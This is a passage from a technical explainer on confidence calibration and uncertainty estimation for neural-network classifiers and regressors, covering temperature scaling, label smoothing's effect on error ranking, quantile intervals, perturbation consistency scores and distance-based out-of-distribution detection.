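$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the MSP, and one below 1 raises it. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give an MSP of 0.87 at $T = 1$ and 0.67 at $T = 2$. An engineer chooses the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on a calibration set, which takes a fraction of a second. This works because the network makes plenty of errors on the calibration set, unlike on the training set, and inflated logits on those errors raise the cross-entropy.

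On CIFAR-100, this single number cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits a full matrix of about 10,000 numbers to the logits, raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 calibration images.

Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits of one input in order, so temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. It can change the order of different inputs, though. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by MSP unchanged. That is true with two classes, where the MSP depends only on the margin. With three or more it can fail, as these inputs show:

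| Logits | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 2$ | Logit margin | Top logit minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 2 | 1.33 |
| (1, 0, −10) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1 | 4 |

The first input scores higher at $T = 1$ and lower at $T = 2$, and the order switches at about $T = 1.44$. The last two columns explain why. As the temperature approaches zero, ranking by MSP comes to agree with ranking by logit margin. At high temperatures the MSP is approximately

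$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_1 - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, and the very low third logit of the second input helps it. So temperature scaling isn't a rescaling of the MSP, which could never reorder inputs. It also changes how much the unlikely classes count.

For an underconfident network, the best temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence. Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016, but found that the correction could increase the error when the data changed. Corrupting images tends to lower accuracy more than confidence, which closes the gap between them in an underconfident network. A temperature fitted on clean images can then make the network overconfident. At the two highest of five levels of corruption, temperature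 scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034.

Results on ImageNet may not hold for other uses either. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches of an image, were better calibrated than transformers on four sets of medical images, whether the designs were old or recent.

### How calibration methods can hide errors

Temperature scaling leaves the network's weights alone. Other methods improve calibration by changing the training, and these can do more damage to the ranking. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, an earlier paper from the group that later found the damage done by label smoothing on CIFAR-10, tested five such methods. They trained four kinds of network three times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ran a further test on ImageNet. These are the averages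 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, using the MSP as the score:

| Training method | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 |
| Penalty on large logits | 0.872 | 0.0142 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| CS-KD (makes predictions within a class agree) | 0.859 | 0.0180 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 |

Mixup cut this network's calibration error from 4.1% to 3.0% but made wrong predictions harder to pick out. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing worsened calibration on the correctly classified images alone. Both methods lowered the average calibration error by making correct predictions underconfident, which moved their scores into the same range as those of wrong predictions.

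The harm varied. On CIFAR-100, mixup gave a lower average AURC than standard training on three of the four networks, most clearly on ConvMixer, where it fell from 0.077 to 0.071. However, a lower AURC can come from fewer errors as well as from better ranking.

Label smoothing damages the ranking of inputs by confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) attribute this to real networks fitting some inputs better than others. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 for the correct class with $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and gives every other class $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to Hein and colleagues' scaling factor.) A network that fitted these targets perfectly would be less confident on every input but would keep the inputs in the same order.

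The argument starts from the gradient, which tells the training procedure how far to push each logit. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push on the largest logit. Averaged over the possible labels, its strength is

$$\alpha\left(1 - r(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is about 0.095 when the chance of error is 5%, and about 0.040 when it is 60%. Label smoothing therefore holds down the top logits of probable right answers more than twice as hard as those of probable errors, which narrows the gap that a detector needs.

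Xia and colleagues tested this on two ImageNet classifiers, one convolutional and one a transformer, and on a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. They varied only the smoothing strength $\alpha$ between training runs. Stronger smoothing made the networks' confidence a worse guide to which predictions were wrong, even where it slightly improved accuracy. When they required an error rate of at most 1% on ImageNet, the classifiers trained with label smoothing could answer for almost none of the images. In one street scene, both versions of the pixel network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the version trained with label smoothing was highly confident in the mistake.

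Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to train the network towards a "flat minimum", a set of weights at which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Their intuition, which they do not prove, is that a right prediction with a wide gap between the classes can survive such changes, so weights that keep right predictions stable should also give them higher confidence than wrong ones. They combined two existing techniques, one that averages the weights from many points in training and one that minimises the loss under the worst small change to the weights.

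For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut the calibration error from 4.1% to 0.5%. On corrupted versions of the images, the AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.847. However, a team with a finished network would have to retrain it to get these gains.

### Repairing the ranking without retraining

Cattelan and Silva looked for a repair that uses only the logits. They subtract the average logit from each one, divide by a measure of the logits' overall size, and take the largest result as the score:

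$$s(x) = \frac{z_1 - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how much the largest logits dominate the denominator. An engineer tries a few whole numbers, keeps the one with the lowest AURC on labelled images, and uses the MSP instead if none improves on it.

This can correct cases where MSP ranks two inputs wrongly, as an example with 1,000 classes shows. Inputs A and B both have a top logit of 8. A's runner-up is 2 and its other 998 logits are 1, while B's runner-up is 7.5 and its other 998 logits are −3. B's label has a close rival, yet its MSP is 0.62 against 0.52 for A. This happens because A's 998 unlikely classes together account for nearly half of its probability, though each has only a tiny share. Subtracting the average brings those logits close to zero, where they hardly affect the denominator. With $p = 5$, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.89.

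Cattelan and Silva tried the method on 84 ImageNet classifiers. It clearly improved the ranking for 58 of them, and the other 26 did best with the MSP. EfficientNet-V2-XL improved most, with its rescaled AURC falling from 0.440 to 0.169. With the MSP, no threshold could bring that network's selective risk below 5%. With the method, it could answer on 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose $p$ nearly as well as possible.

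They had expected to be correcting overconfidence, but the networks that the repair helped were underconfident, and those with very high MSPs tended to rank their errors well already. They suspected that label smoothing and mixup were responsible, and experiments by Xia and colleagues support this for label smoothing. Xia and colleagues also found that normalising the logits undid the damage from label smoothing. They explain that normalisation lowers confidence as the top logit grows, which offsets the relative boost in confidence that smoothing had given to probable errors.

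Simpler methods achieved much of the same gain. Normalisation lowered the rescaled AURC by 0.069 on average over the 84 networks, with the MSP kept wherever it was better. The plain logit margin lowered it by 0.055 and needs no tuning beyond the choice between the margin and the MSP. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.058 when Cattelan and Silva chose the temperature for the best AURC, but by only 0.037 when they chose it in the usual way, to fit the probabilities. The best temperature for ranking errors was generally below 1, which brings the MSP closer to the margin.

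Zhu and colleagues had found almost no gain from temperature scaling, even when they chose the best temperature on the test images. The two results are compatible, since temperature scaling can improve little when a network's MSP already ranks errors well.

Normalising the logits still helped when the images were corrupted. A 50-layer network classified 80.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 58.9% at the second of five levels of corruption. By abstaining on some of the corrupted images, it could regain its original accuracy on the rest. It could then classify 52.3% of the corrupted images using the MSP, and 58.6% using normalised logits tuned only on clean images.

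On clean images, the MSP is still difficult to improve on. Kalita and Singh compared it with a score based on whether a prediction survives mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, the MSP was better on average at detecting errors on clean images in every family of models. But they also altered images to mislead the network, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. The MSP separated clean images from these altered ones with an AUROC of only 0.37, which means the altered images usually had higher confidence.

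## Can a detector respond to noise and small changes in the input?

Noise in the data and sensitivity to small changes in the input can occur separately. Two identical flats in the same building can sell for different prices because some buyers are in a hurry and others bargain. Despite this noise, a network that receives only a flat's size and address predicts the same price for both, and changing the size by 1% barely moves its prediction. A sharp photograph of a cat has one correct label, with no noise, but a network may switch from "cat" to "dog" after someone rotates the photograph by two degrees.

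A detector can measure noise only if it learns how much the targets of similar inputs vary. It can measure fragility by changing an input slightly and running the network again.

### Learning how widely the targets spread

A classifier can express noisy labels by dividing its probability between classes, but a network that predicts a number usually gives a single value, with no indication of the spread around it. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) captures this spread by training a network to predict quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the target falls below with probability $\tau$. If 90% of deliveries to an address arrive within 50 minutes, the 0.9 quantile is 50 minutes.

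The network learns a quantile from a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For a target $y$ and a prediction $\hat y$, it is

$$\ell_\tau(y, \hat y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - \hat y) & \text{if } y \geq \hat y \\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, a prediction that is 10 minutes too low costs 9 and one that is 10 minutes too high costs 1, so training pushes the predictions up. To see where they stop, let $F(\hat y)$ be the share of targets below the prediction. Raising the prediction slightly adds to the loss at a rate of $1-\tau$ for each target below it, and reduces the loss at a rate of $\tau$ for each target above it. On average, the loss changes at the rate

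$$(1-\tau)F(\hat y) - \tau\,(1 - F(\hat y)) = F(\hat y) - \tau$$

This is negative when less than 90% of the targets lie below the prediction and positive when more than 90% do. The loss is therefore lowest when exactly 90% lie below it, which makes the prediction the 0.9 quantile.

An engineer could train one network per level, but separately trained quantiles can cross. The predicted 0.65 quantile might lie above the predicted 0.8 quantile, which is impossible for real quantiles. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz instead give a single network the level $\tau$ as an extra input and draw a new random level for every example at every training step. They call this simultaneous quantile regression, and it makes crossing much rarer. The network $f(x, \tau)$ is still deterministic, and two of its outputs give a 95% prediction interval with the width

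$$u(x) = f(x, 0.975) - f(x, 0.025)$$

If deliveries to a nearby address take 20 to 30 minutes and those across a river take 20 to 75, the intervals are 10 and 55 minutes wide. A detector can use this width as a proxy for uncertainty and withhold the second prediction. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, so the interval can extend much further above the median than below it.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz tested 95% quantile intervals on eight standard datasets, with targets such as the strength of concrete and the energy use of buildings. The intervals contained between 92% and 95% of the test targets. Only one of the five competing methods also produced acceptable intervals on all eight datasets. That method assumes bell-curve noise and predicts the variance. The quantile intervals, which don't need that assumption, were narrower than that method's on five datasets, equally wide on one and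 wider on two.

### When a low pinball loss gives bad intervals

A flexible network can reduce the pinball loss by making its intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, it memorises every training target and predicts that value at every quantile level, so its pinball loss and the width of its intervals are both zero on the training data. In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that for any set of quantile predictions that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, another set has a lower pinball loss and worse calibration. In a simulated example, the loss on test data kept falling while calibration worsened, and the final intervals were narrower than the true noise.

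Chung and colleagues also compared methods on the eight datasets that Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz used. On the ship-engine dataset, the stated and observed probabilities from simultaneous quantile regression differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. An alternative method reduced the difference to 2.3 points and gave narrower intervals. It first estimates quantiles from the errors on neighbouring training examples, then fits a model to those estimates. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz reported good coverage on the same dataset, but they checked only the chosen interval and kept only models that covered 92.5% to 97.5% of a validation set. Chung and colleagues checked all levels, which is a harder test.

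Newer networks can have milder forms of this problem. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) reports coverage close to the stated level on most of its datasets, but on METABRIC, a collection of breast cancer records, the 50% intervals covered 43% to 47% of cases and the 80% intervals 72% to 78%. Quantile intervals have no formal guarantee on their own, as *QUTCC* (2025) points out, but a separate calibration step can add one.

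Quantile intervals also reveal little about missing evidence. In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) simulated data with equal noise everywhere and aimed for 90% coverage. Their quantile intervals covered about 90% of the true values where training examples were plentiful, but too few where examples were sparse. They therefore added a second term, the disagreement among an ensemble of models, and chose the weight of each term using held-out data. When they combined simultaneous quantile regression with an ensemble of neural networks, the 95% intervals on 17 datasets were about 13% narrower on average than those from quantile regression alone. This combination requires training several networks.

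Their experiment with house prices shows how the two terms respond to different changes. When the models received only 2 of the 80 recorded features of each house, the ensemble term was 0.03 times as large as the noise term. With all 80 features it was 7.7 times as large. The 78 withheld features had acted as noise. When Azizi and colleagues then kept all 80 features but only a fifth of the training data, the ratio rose to about 250. (That figure is approximate at best, since the chosen weight was the largest they allowed.)

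### Altering the input

Scores based on altered inputs need no new training. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (2019) computes such scores for networks that predict a number for every pixel, such as the distance to each point in a photograph. The method makes small changes to the image or the network's internal features and uses the variance of the resulting predictions as a proxy for uncertainty.

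Let $Z$ be the prediction after a random perturbation, with average $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ and variance $V$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often $Z$ can stray far from its average:

$$P(|Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]| \geq t) \leq \frac{V}{t^2}$$

This bounds the distance from the average prediction, but a failure is a large distance from the true value $y$. If the average prediction lies within $C$ of the truth, then for any $t$ above $C$,

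$$P(|Z - y| \geq t) \leq \frac{V}{(t - C)^2}$$

A low variance therefore limits the error only if $C$ is small. For example, an estimate that is three metres too long under every perturbation has zero variance.

Kalita and Singh's study of classifiers, from October 2026, tests whether such scores add anything to the confidence that the network already provides. They altered each image in six mild ways: rotating it by two degrees, raising its brightness by 10%, raising its contrast by 10%, adding faint random noise, blurring it slightly and compressing it as a JPEG file. They computed three scores from the results:

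- Label stability, $S$, is the share of the six altered copies that keep the original label.
- Confidence deviation, $D$, is the average absolute change in the MSP.
- The combined consistency score is $\tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$.

If five of six copies keep the label and the MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the combined score is $(0.833 + 0.94)/2 \approx 0.89$. Confidence deviation misses label changes that leave the MSP the same, such as when an image goes from "cat" at 0.7 to "dog" at 0.7.

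The size of an alteration in pixels is a poor guide to its effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far from the originals as brightening did, but it changed 21.7% of the labels against 2.8%. (These figures come from convolutional networks that kept the weights they had learned on ImageNet, with only a new last layer trained for the task.)

### What has to happen for a label to flip

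Kalita and Singh derived an inequality that explains much of what they later measured. Let $z$ be the logits of the original image and $z'$ those of an altered copy. The displacement is $\Delta = z' - z$, and its size $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let $a$ be the class predicted for the original image and $\gamma$ the logit margin, so $z_a - z_j \geq \gamma$ for every other class $j$.

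If the label flips, some rival has caught up, which means $z_j + \Delta_j \geq z_a + \Delta_a$. Rearranging gives

$$\gamma \;\leq\; z_a - z_j \;\leq\; \Delta_j - \Delta_a \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_j^2} \;\leq\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The third step holds because $2(\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_j^2)$ exceeds $(\Delta_j - \Delta_a)^2$ by $(\Delta_a + \Delta_j)^2$, which can't be negative. The last step adds the squared changes of the remaining classes, which can only increase the total.

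With logits of (4, 2.5, 0), the margin is 1.5, so a flip needs a displacement of at least $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.06$. The smallest such displacement lowers the top logit by 0.75 and raises the runner-up by 0.75, producing a tie at 3.25, which Kalita and Singh count as a flip. Lowering the top logit alone would take a displacement of 1.5. A large displacement doesn't always cause a flip. For example, adding 3 to all three logits gives a displacement of about 5.2 and leaves the label unchanged.

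Whether a label flips thus depends on the margin and the displacement, and the margin is already available from the original image. Altering the image can add information only through the displacement. Suppose two images have the same logits, but the network labels one correctly and the other incorrectly. If the six alterations tend to move both by similar amounts, the stability scores can't help tell them apart. Kalita and Singh proved the general version. If the displacements are independent of correctness once the original logits are known, then

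$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, S, D) = P(\text{correct} \mid z)$$

and no score that uses $S$ and $D$ can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from $z$ alone.

To test whether real networks come close to this condition, they sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and checked whether errors had larger displacements than correct predictions in the same group. The altered copies moved both by nearly the same amount. The average AUROC of displacement was 0.515, barely above chance, and the AUROC exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs.

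### Consistency against confidence

The 201 evaluations covered five families of models. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions on unaltered test images.

| Models | Evaluations | MSP | Combined score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, new last layer only | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers, new last layer only | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
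| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

For the first family, the combined score fell short of the MSP by 0.057, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.073. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute, because the network processed seven images instead of one. In the other four families, it beat the MSP in 9 of 153 evaluations.

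Label stability did worst, partly because six alterations give it only seven possible values, and many images tie at the highest. It was also little use for detecting confident errors, which an MSP threshold misses. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.692 for the combined score and 0.773 for the plain logit margin. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, raising all six alterations to the highest of five strengths cut the combined score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

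One use of altered copies, test-time augmentation, did beat the MSP. It averages the network's probabilities over several versions of an image instead of measuring how much they disagree. With mirror images and two-pixel shifts, the averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, against 0.920 for the MSP. This is compatible with the proof, because the MSP isn't necessarily the best score that can be computed from the logits, and averaging may better estimate the probability that the network is right.

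The gain isn't general, since averaging only matched the MSP on the thirteen mixed designs. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that averaging can make classification worse on small images of bowel tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. The method assumes that the average output over altered copies stays close to the output for the original, and this assumption failed systematically on these images.

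### Where altered copies help

The redundancy proof does not apply when two images can have the same logits but respond differently to an alteration. Kalita and Singh found this with noisy photographs from a public set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. On the four kinds that add random noise, the combined score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC.

Blurring was the most useful single alteration. A score based on it alone reached 0.878 on noisy images, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards was probably caused by the noise, while one that stays was more likely based on the object in the photograph. Noise had also inflated the networks' confidence more than any other corruption, so a second score had more to correct.

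On blurred photographs, however, the combined score did about 0.04 worse than the margin, and over all 19 corruptions it was slightly behind the MSP (0.828 against 0.835). An operator would therefore need to know when to rely on it. Kalita and Singh tried to learn this from data by fitting a model that weighs the stability scores against the confidence scores. The gain on noisy images depended on which labelled examples they used to fit it:

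| Examples used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, with all kinds of noise left out | 0.002 |

The gain almost vanished unless the fitting data included some kind of noise. For blur, a combination fitted on the other families of corruption reduced the AUROC by 0.046. The stability scores may benefit a team that expects sensor noise and can label examples of it, but they offer little protection against an unanticipated shift. The scores can also help flag images that someone has deliberately altered to mislead a network, although an attacker who knows about the check can evade it.

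### A certificate that needs no labels

The inequality also implies that if an image's margin is more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest displacement caused by the six alterations, no alteration can flip its label. Checking this directly would require running all six, so Kalita and Singh estimate a safe margin from other images.

For each image in a calibration set, the method computes $R$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the image's largest displacement. This requires only logits, so the images don't need labels. The method then sorts the values of $R$, chooses a threshold $q$ near the top, and certifies a new image if its margin exceeds $q$.

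Suppose there are 19 calibration images and $q$ is the second-largest of their $R$ values. If a certified image flips, then by the inequality its $R$ is at least as large as its margin, and therefore larger than $q$. This puts its $R$ among the top two of the twenty values. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its $R$ is equally likely to have any of the twenty ranks, so the chance that an image is certified and then flips is at most 2 in 20, or 10%.

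For $n$ calibration images and a permitted probability $\beta$, the threshold is the $m$-th smallest value of $R$, where $m$ is $(n+1)(1-\beta)$ rounded up. Testing a new image then takes only one run of the network.

With $\beta = 0.05$, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, and the bound held in all 84 runs. In the worst run, 0.3% of images were certified but then changed label. Labels were correct for 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest, so the certificate can also filter for correct labels. This filter takes little compute but rejects most images.

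The guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable, not the share of certified images that are unstable. On CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images for the convolutional networks, so the total would have stayed below the 5% limit even if the label of every certified image had changed. For transformers on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, it certified 63.5% of images, so the limit does restrict how many of them can be unstable. The guarantee also covers only the six alterations and relies on new images resembling the calibration set. Most importantly, it covers changes of label rather than errors, and a guarantee about errors requires labelled data.

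### Stable but wrong

Small changes to an input can show that a prediction depends on fragile details, but they can't expose a mistake that the network makes on the original and all its altered copies. For example, a classifier that labels every eye scan "normal" never changes its label when a scan is altered, yet it is wrong about every diseased eye.

Kalita and Singh found a less extreme case in a set of retinal scans with four classes, three of them diseases. A ResNet-18 with a new last layer classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly, yet its predicted labels stayed the same after 91.3% of the alterations. The network's other weights came from training on everyday photographs, which might explain the errors. But a ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans was also much more stable than accurate, with 95.3% label stability and 75.3% accuracy.

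The mix of classes partly explains this. Normal eyes made up 47.2% of the training scans and eyes with drusen (deposits under the retina) 8.0%, while each class made up a quarter of the test set. The first network had learned to predict drusen rarely and recognised only 12% of the cases, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

A known change in class frequencies can be corrected without retraining. The correction divides each class's frequency in use by its frequency in training and adds the logarithm of the result to that class's logit. This raises the drusen logit by $\log(0.25/0.080) \approx 1.14$ and lowers the normal logit by about 0.64. Across all the retinal models, the share of drusen cases recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The gap between the average combined score and accuracy shrank from 0.264 to 0.162, and the cause of the remaining gap is unknown.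 When Kalita and Singh instead estimated the new frequencies from unlabelled scans, the gap shrank only to 0.224.

They then produced the same effect on purpose by training a new last layer on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat photographs. They tested it on equal numbers of every class. The network correctly classified 9% of the birds and cats, down from 77% with the full training set, but its labels for them still did not change under 82% of the alterations.

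## How can a detector tell that the training data offer no evidence?

A network trained on very few images of birds can give a bird image the same wrong label after every small alteration, so checking the label's stability won't reveal the gap in the training data. A detector might reveal it by measuring how far a new input lies from the training examples, and can withhold the prediction when the distance is too large.

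Pixels are a poor basis for this comparison because moving a photograph of a cat three pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values, although the cat looks the same. Detectors therefore usually compare penultimate features, since training has brought the features of each class close together.

### Distances from classes and examples

One option is to measure the distance from the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. But features vary more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

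$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the training features vary around their class averages. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that is 2 away from the class average in only the first feature has a squared distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input that is 2 away in only the second has a squared distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

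This distance treats each class as a single cloud around its average. If a "car" class contains one cluster of side views and another of front views, the average falls between them, where there may be no examples. An input there would still count as perfectly typical. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far the new input is from its $k$-th closest training example. The detector has to store the training features, but it needs no assumption about the shape of a class.

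### Densities

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates how common an input's features are. As *probly* (2026), which describes a set of uncertainty methods, explains, DDU fits a separate bell curve in many dimensions to each class:

$$p(\phi) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. A low density signals missing evidence, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities signals noise. DDU thus keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate.

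Fitting a covariance matrix to each class takes many examples. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per class, so the estimated matrix has no inverse without a correction.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, avoid the bell curves. With two classes, they estimate the probability $\eta(x)$ of the first class by a vote among the training examples, in which closer examples count for more. Their total uncertainty is

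$$U(x) = \min(\eta,\, 1 - \eta) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\tau, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{m}$$

where $m$ is roughly the number of training examples near $x$. (They write it as the number of training examples times the density at $x$, divided by a constant.) The first term is the error rate of the best possible classifier. The second limits the extra error that comes from estimating $\eta$ with few examples.

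If $\eta = 0.9$ and $m = 100$, the terms are 0.10 and 0.05. If only four examples are nearby, the first term is still 0.10 but the second rises to 0.24. However, if all the neighbours have the same label, the estimated $\eta(1-\eta)$ is zero, so the formula, taken literally, makes the second term zero too, however few neighbours there are. This is a weakness of the formula.

In a two-dimensional example with 2,000 training points, this method and DDU gave similar results. With 200 points, DDU missed the uncertain area between the classes, but the neighbour vote found it.

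### Certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz look for properties that all the training features share. They train a set of functions, called certificates, to output zero for every training example, so that a value far from zero signals an unfamiliar input. With linear certificates as the columns of a matrix $C$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(C^\top \phi(x_i),\, 0\big) + \lambda\, \lVert C^\top C - I \rVert$$

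and the score for a new input is $\lVert C^\top \phi(x) \rVert^2$. Without the second term, training could set $C$ to zero and learn nothing. That term pushes each certificate towards length 1 and makes the certificates perpendicular to one another, which is why they are called orthonormal.

Suppose two features are always nearly equal in the training data. A certificate can then compute their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the square of the result is the score. An input with features (3, 1) scores 2, and one with (3, 3) scores 0. But (100, 100) also scores 0, even if no training feature exceeded 5. Linear certificates trained with a squared loss measure distance only along the directions in which the training data vary least. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz find the same limit for Gaussian data, where certificates can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs only if the two differ enough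 in these directions.

An engineer can train the certificates on a finished network's features and set the threshold at a high percentile of their scores on familiar data.

### Feature collapse

All of these scores fail if unfamiliar inputs have familiar features. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse and illustrates it with two input variables. Both are usually between about −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier can ignore the second variable, so its features may be the same for (1, 0) and (1, 1000). A detector that uses only the features then cannot distinguish the unfamiliar input (1, 1000) from the familiar (1, 0).

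The same thing happens with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

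Some methods try to prevent collapse by tying distances between features to distances between inputs:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \;\leq\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. A function that meets both limits is bi-Lipschitz.

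Residual networks such as ResNet-18 make this easier, because most of their blocks add a correction to their input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times as much as its input, with $c$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\leq\; (1+c)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by rescaling each layer's weights according to the most that the layer can stretch any input.

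The resulting guarantee is weak in a deep network, since ten blocks with $c = 0.5$ could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The lower limit also cannot hold for every pair of images. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour photograph to 512 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features.

Collapse isn't always a fault. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that a value of 1000 should raise an alarm if the ignored variable is a medical measurement, but can rightly be ignored if the variable is the temperature on a distant planet. Forcing a network to represent irrelevant changes can make accurate classification harder.

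### Distance inside the classifier

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), van Amersfoort and colleagues' own method, replaces the softmax layer with distances. Each class has a reference point $e_c$, called a centroid, and a matrix $W_c$ that maps the features into the same space. The score for class $c$ is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\,\phi(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

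where $n$ is the number of coordinates in the centroid and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The class with the largest score becomes the label, and that score is the confidence. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the value *probly* uses, an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and one of 0.04 gives 0.14. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to add up to one, so an input can score near zero for every class.

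Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and sums the cross-entropy losses. Each centroid follows a moving average of its class's mapped features. To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty on the gradient, which measures how fast the summed scores change with the input:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The penalty applies to gradients that are too small as well as too large. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiments, penalising only large gradients was not enough. They call their explanation of this result speculative, because the penalty controls change only along the gradient, and the features could still collapse in every perpendicular direction. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network whose design guarantees both the lower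 and upper distance limits.

Kotelevskii and colleagues could not train a usable DUQ model on larger problems (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and attributed this to the gradient penalty. After they switched to spectral normalisation and tuned the settings carefully, DUQ detected photographs of house numbers almost as well as DDU on average (88.7 against 89.6), but its results varied far more (±6.3 against ±1.6).

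The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes the logits themselves depend on distance. In its ideal form, each logit is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

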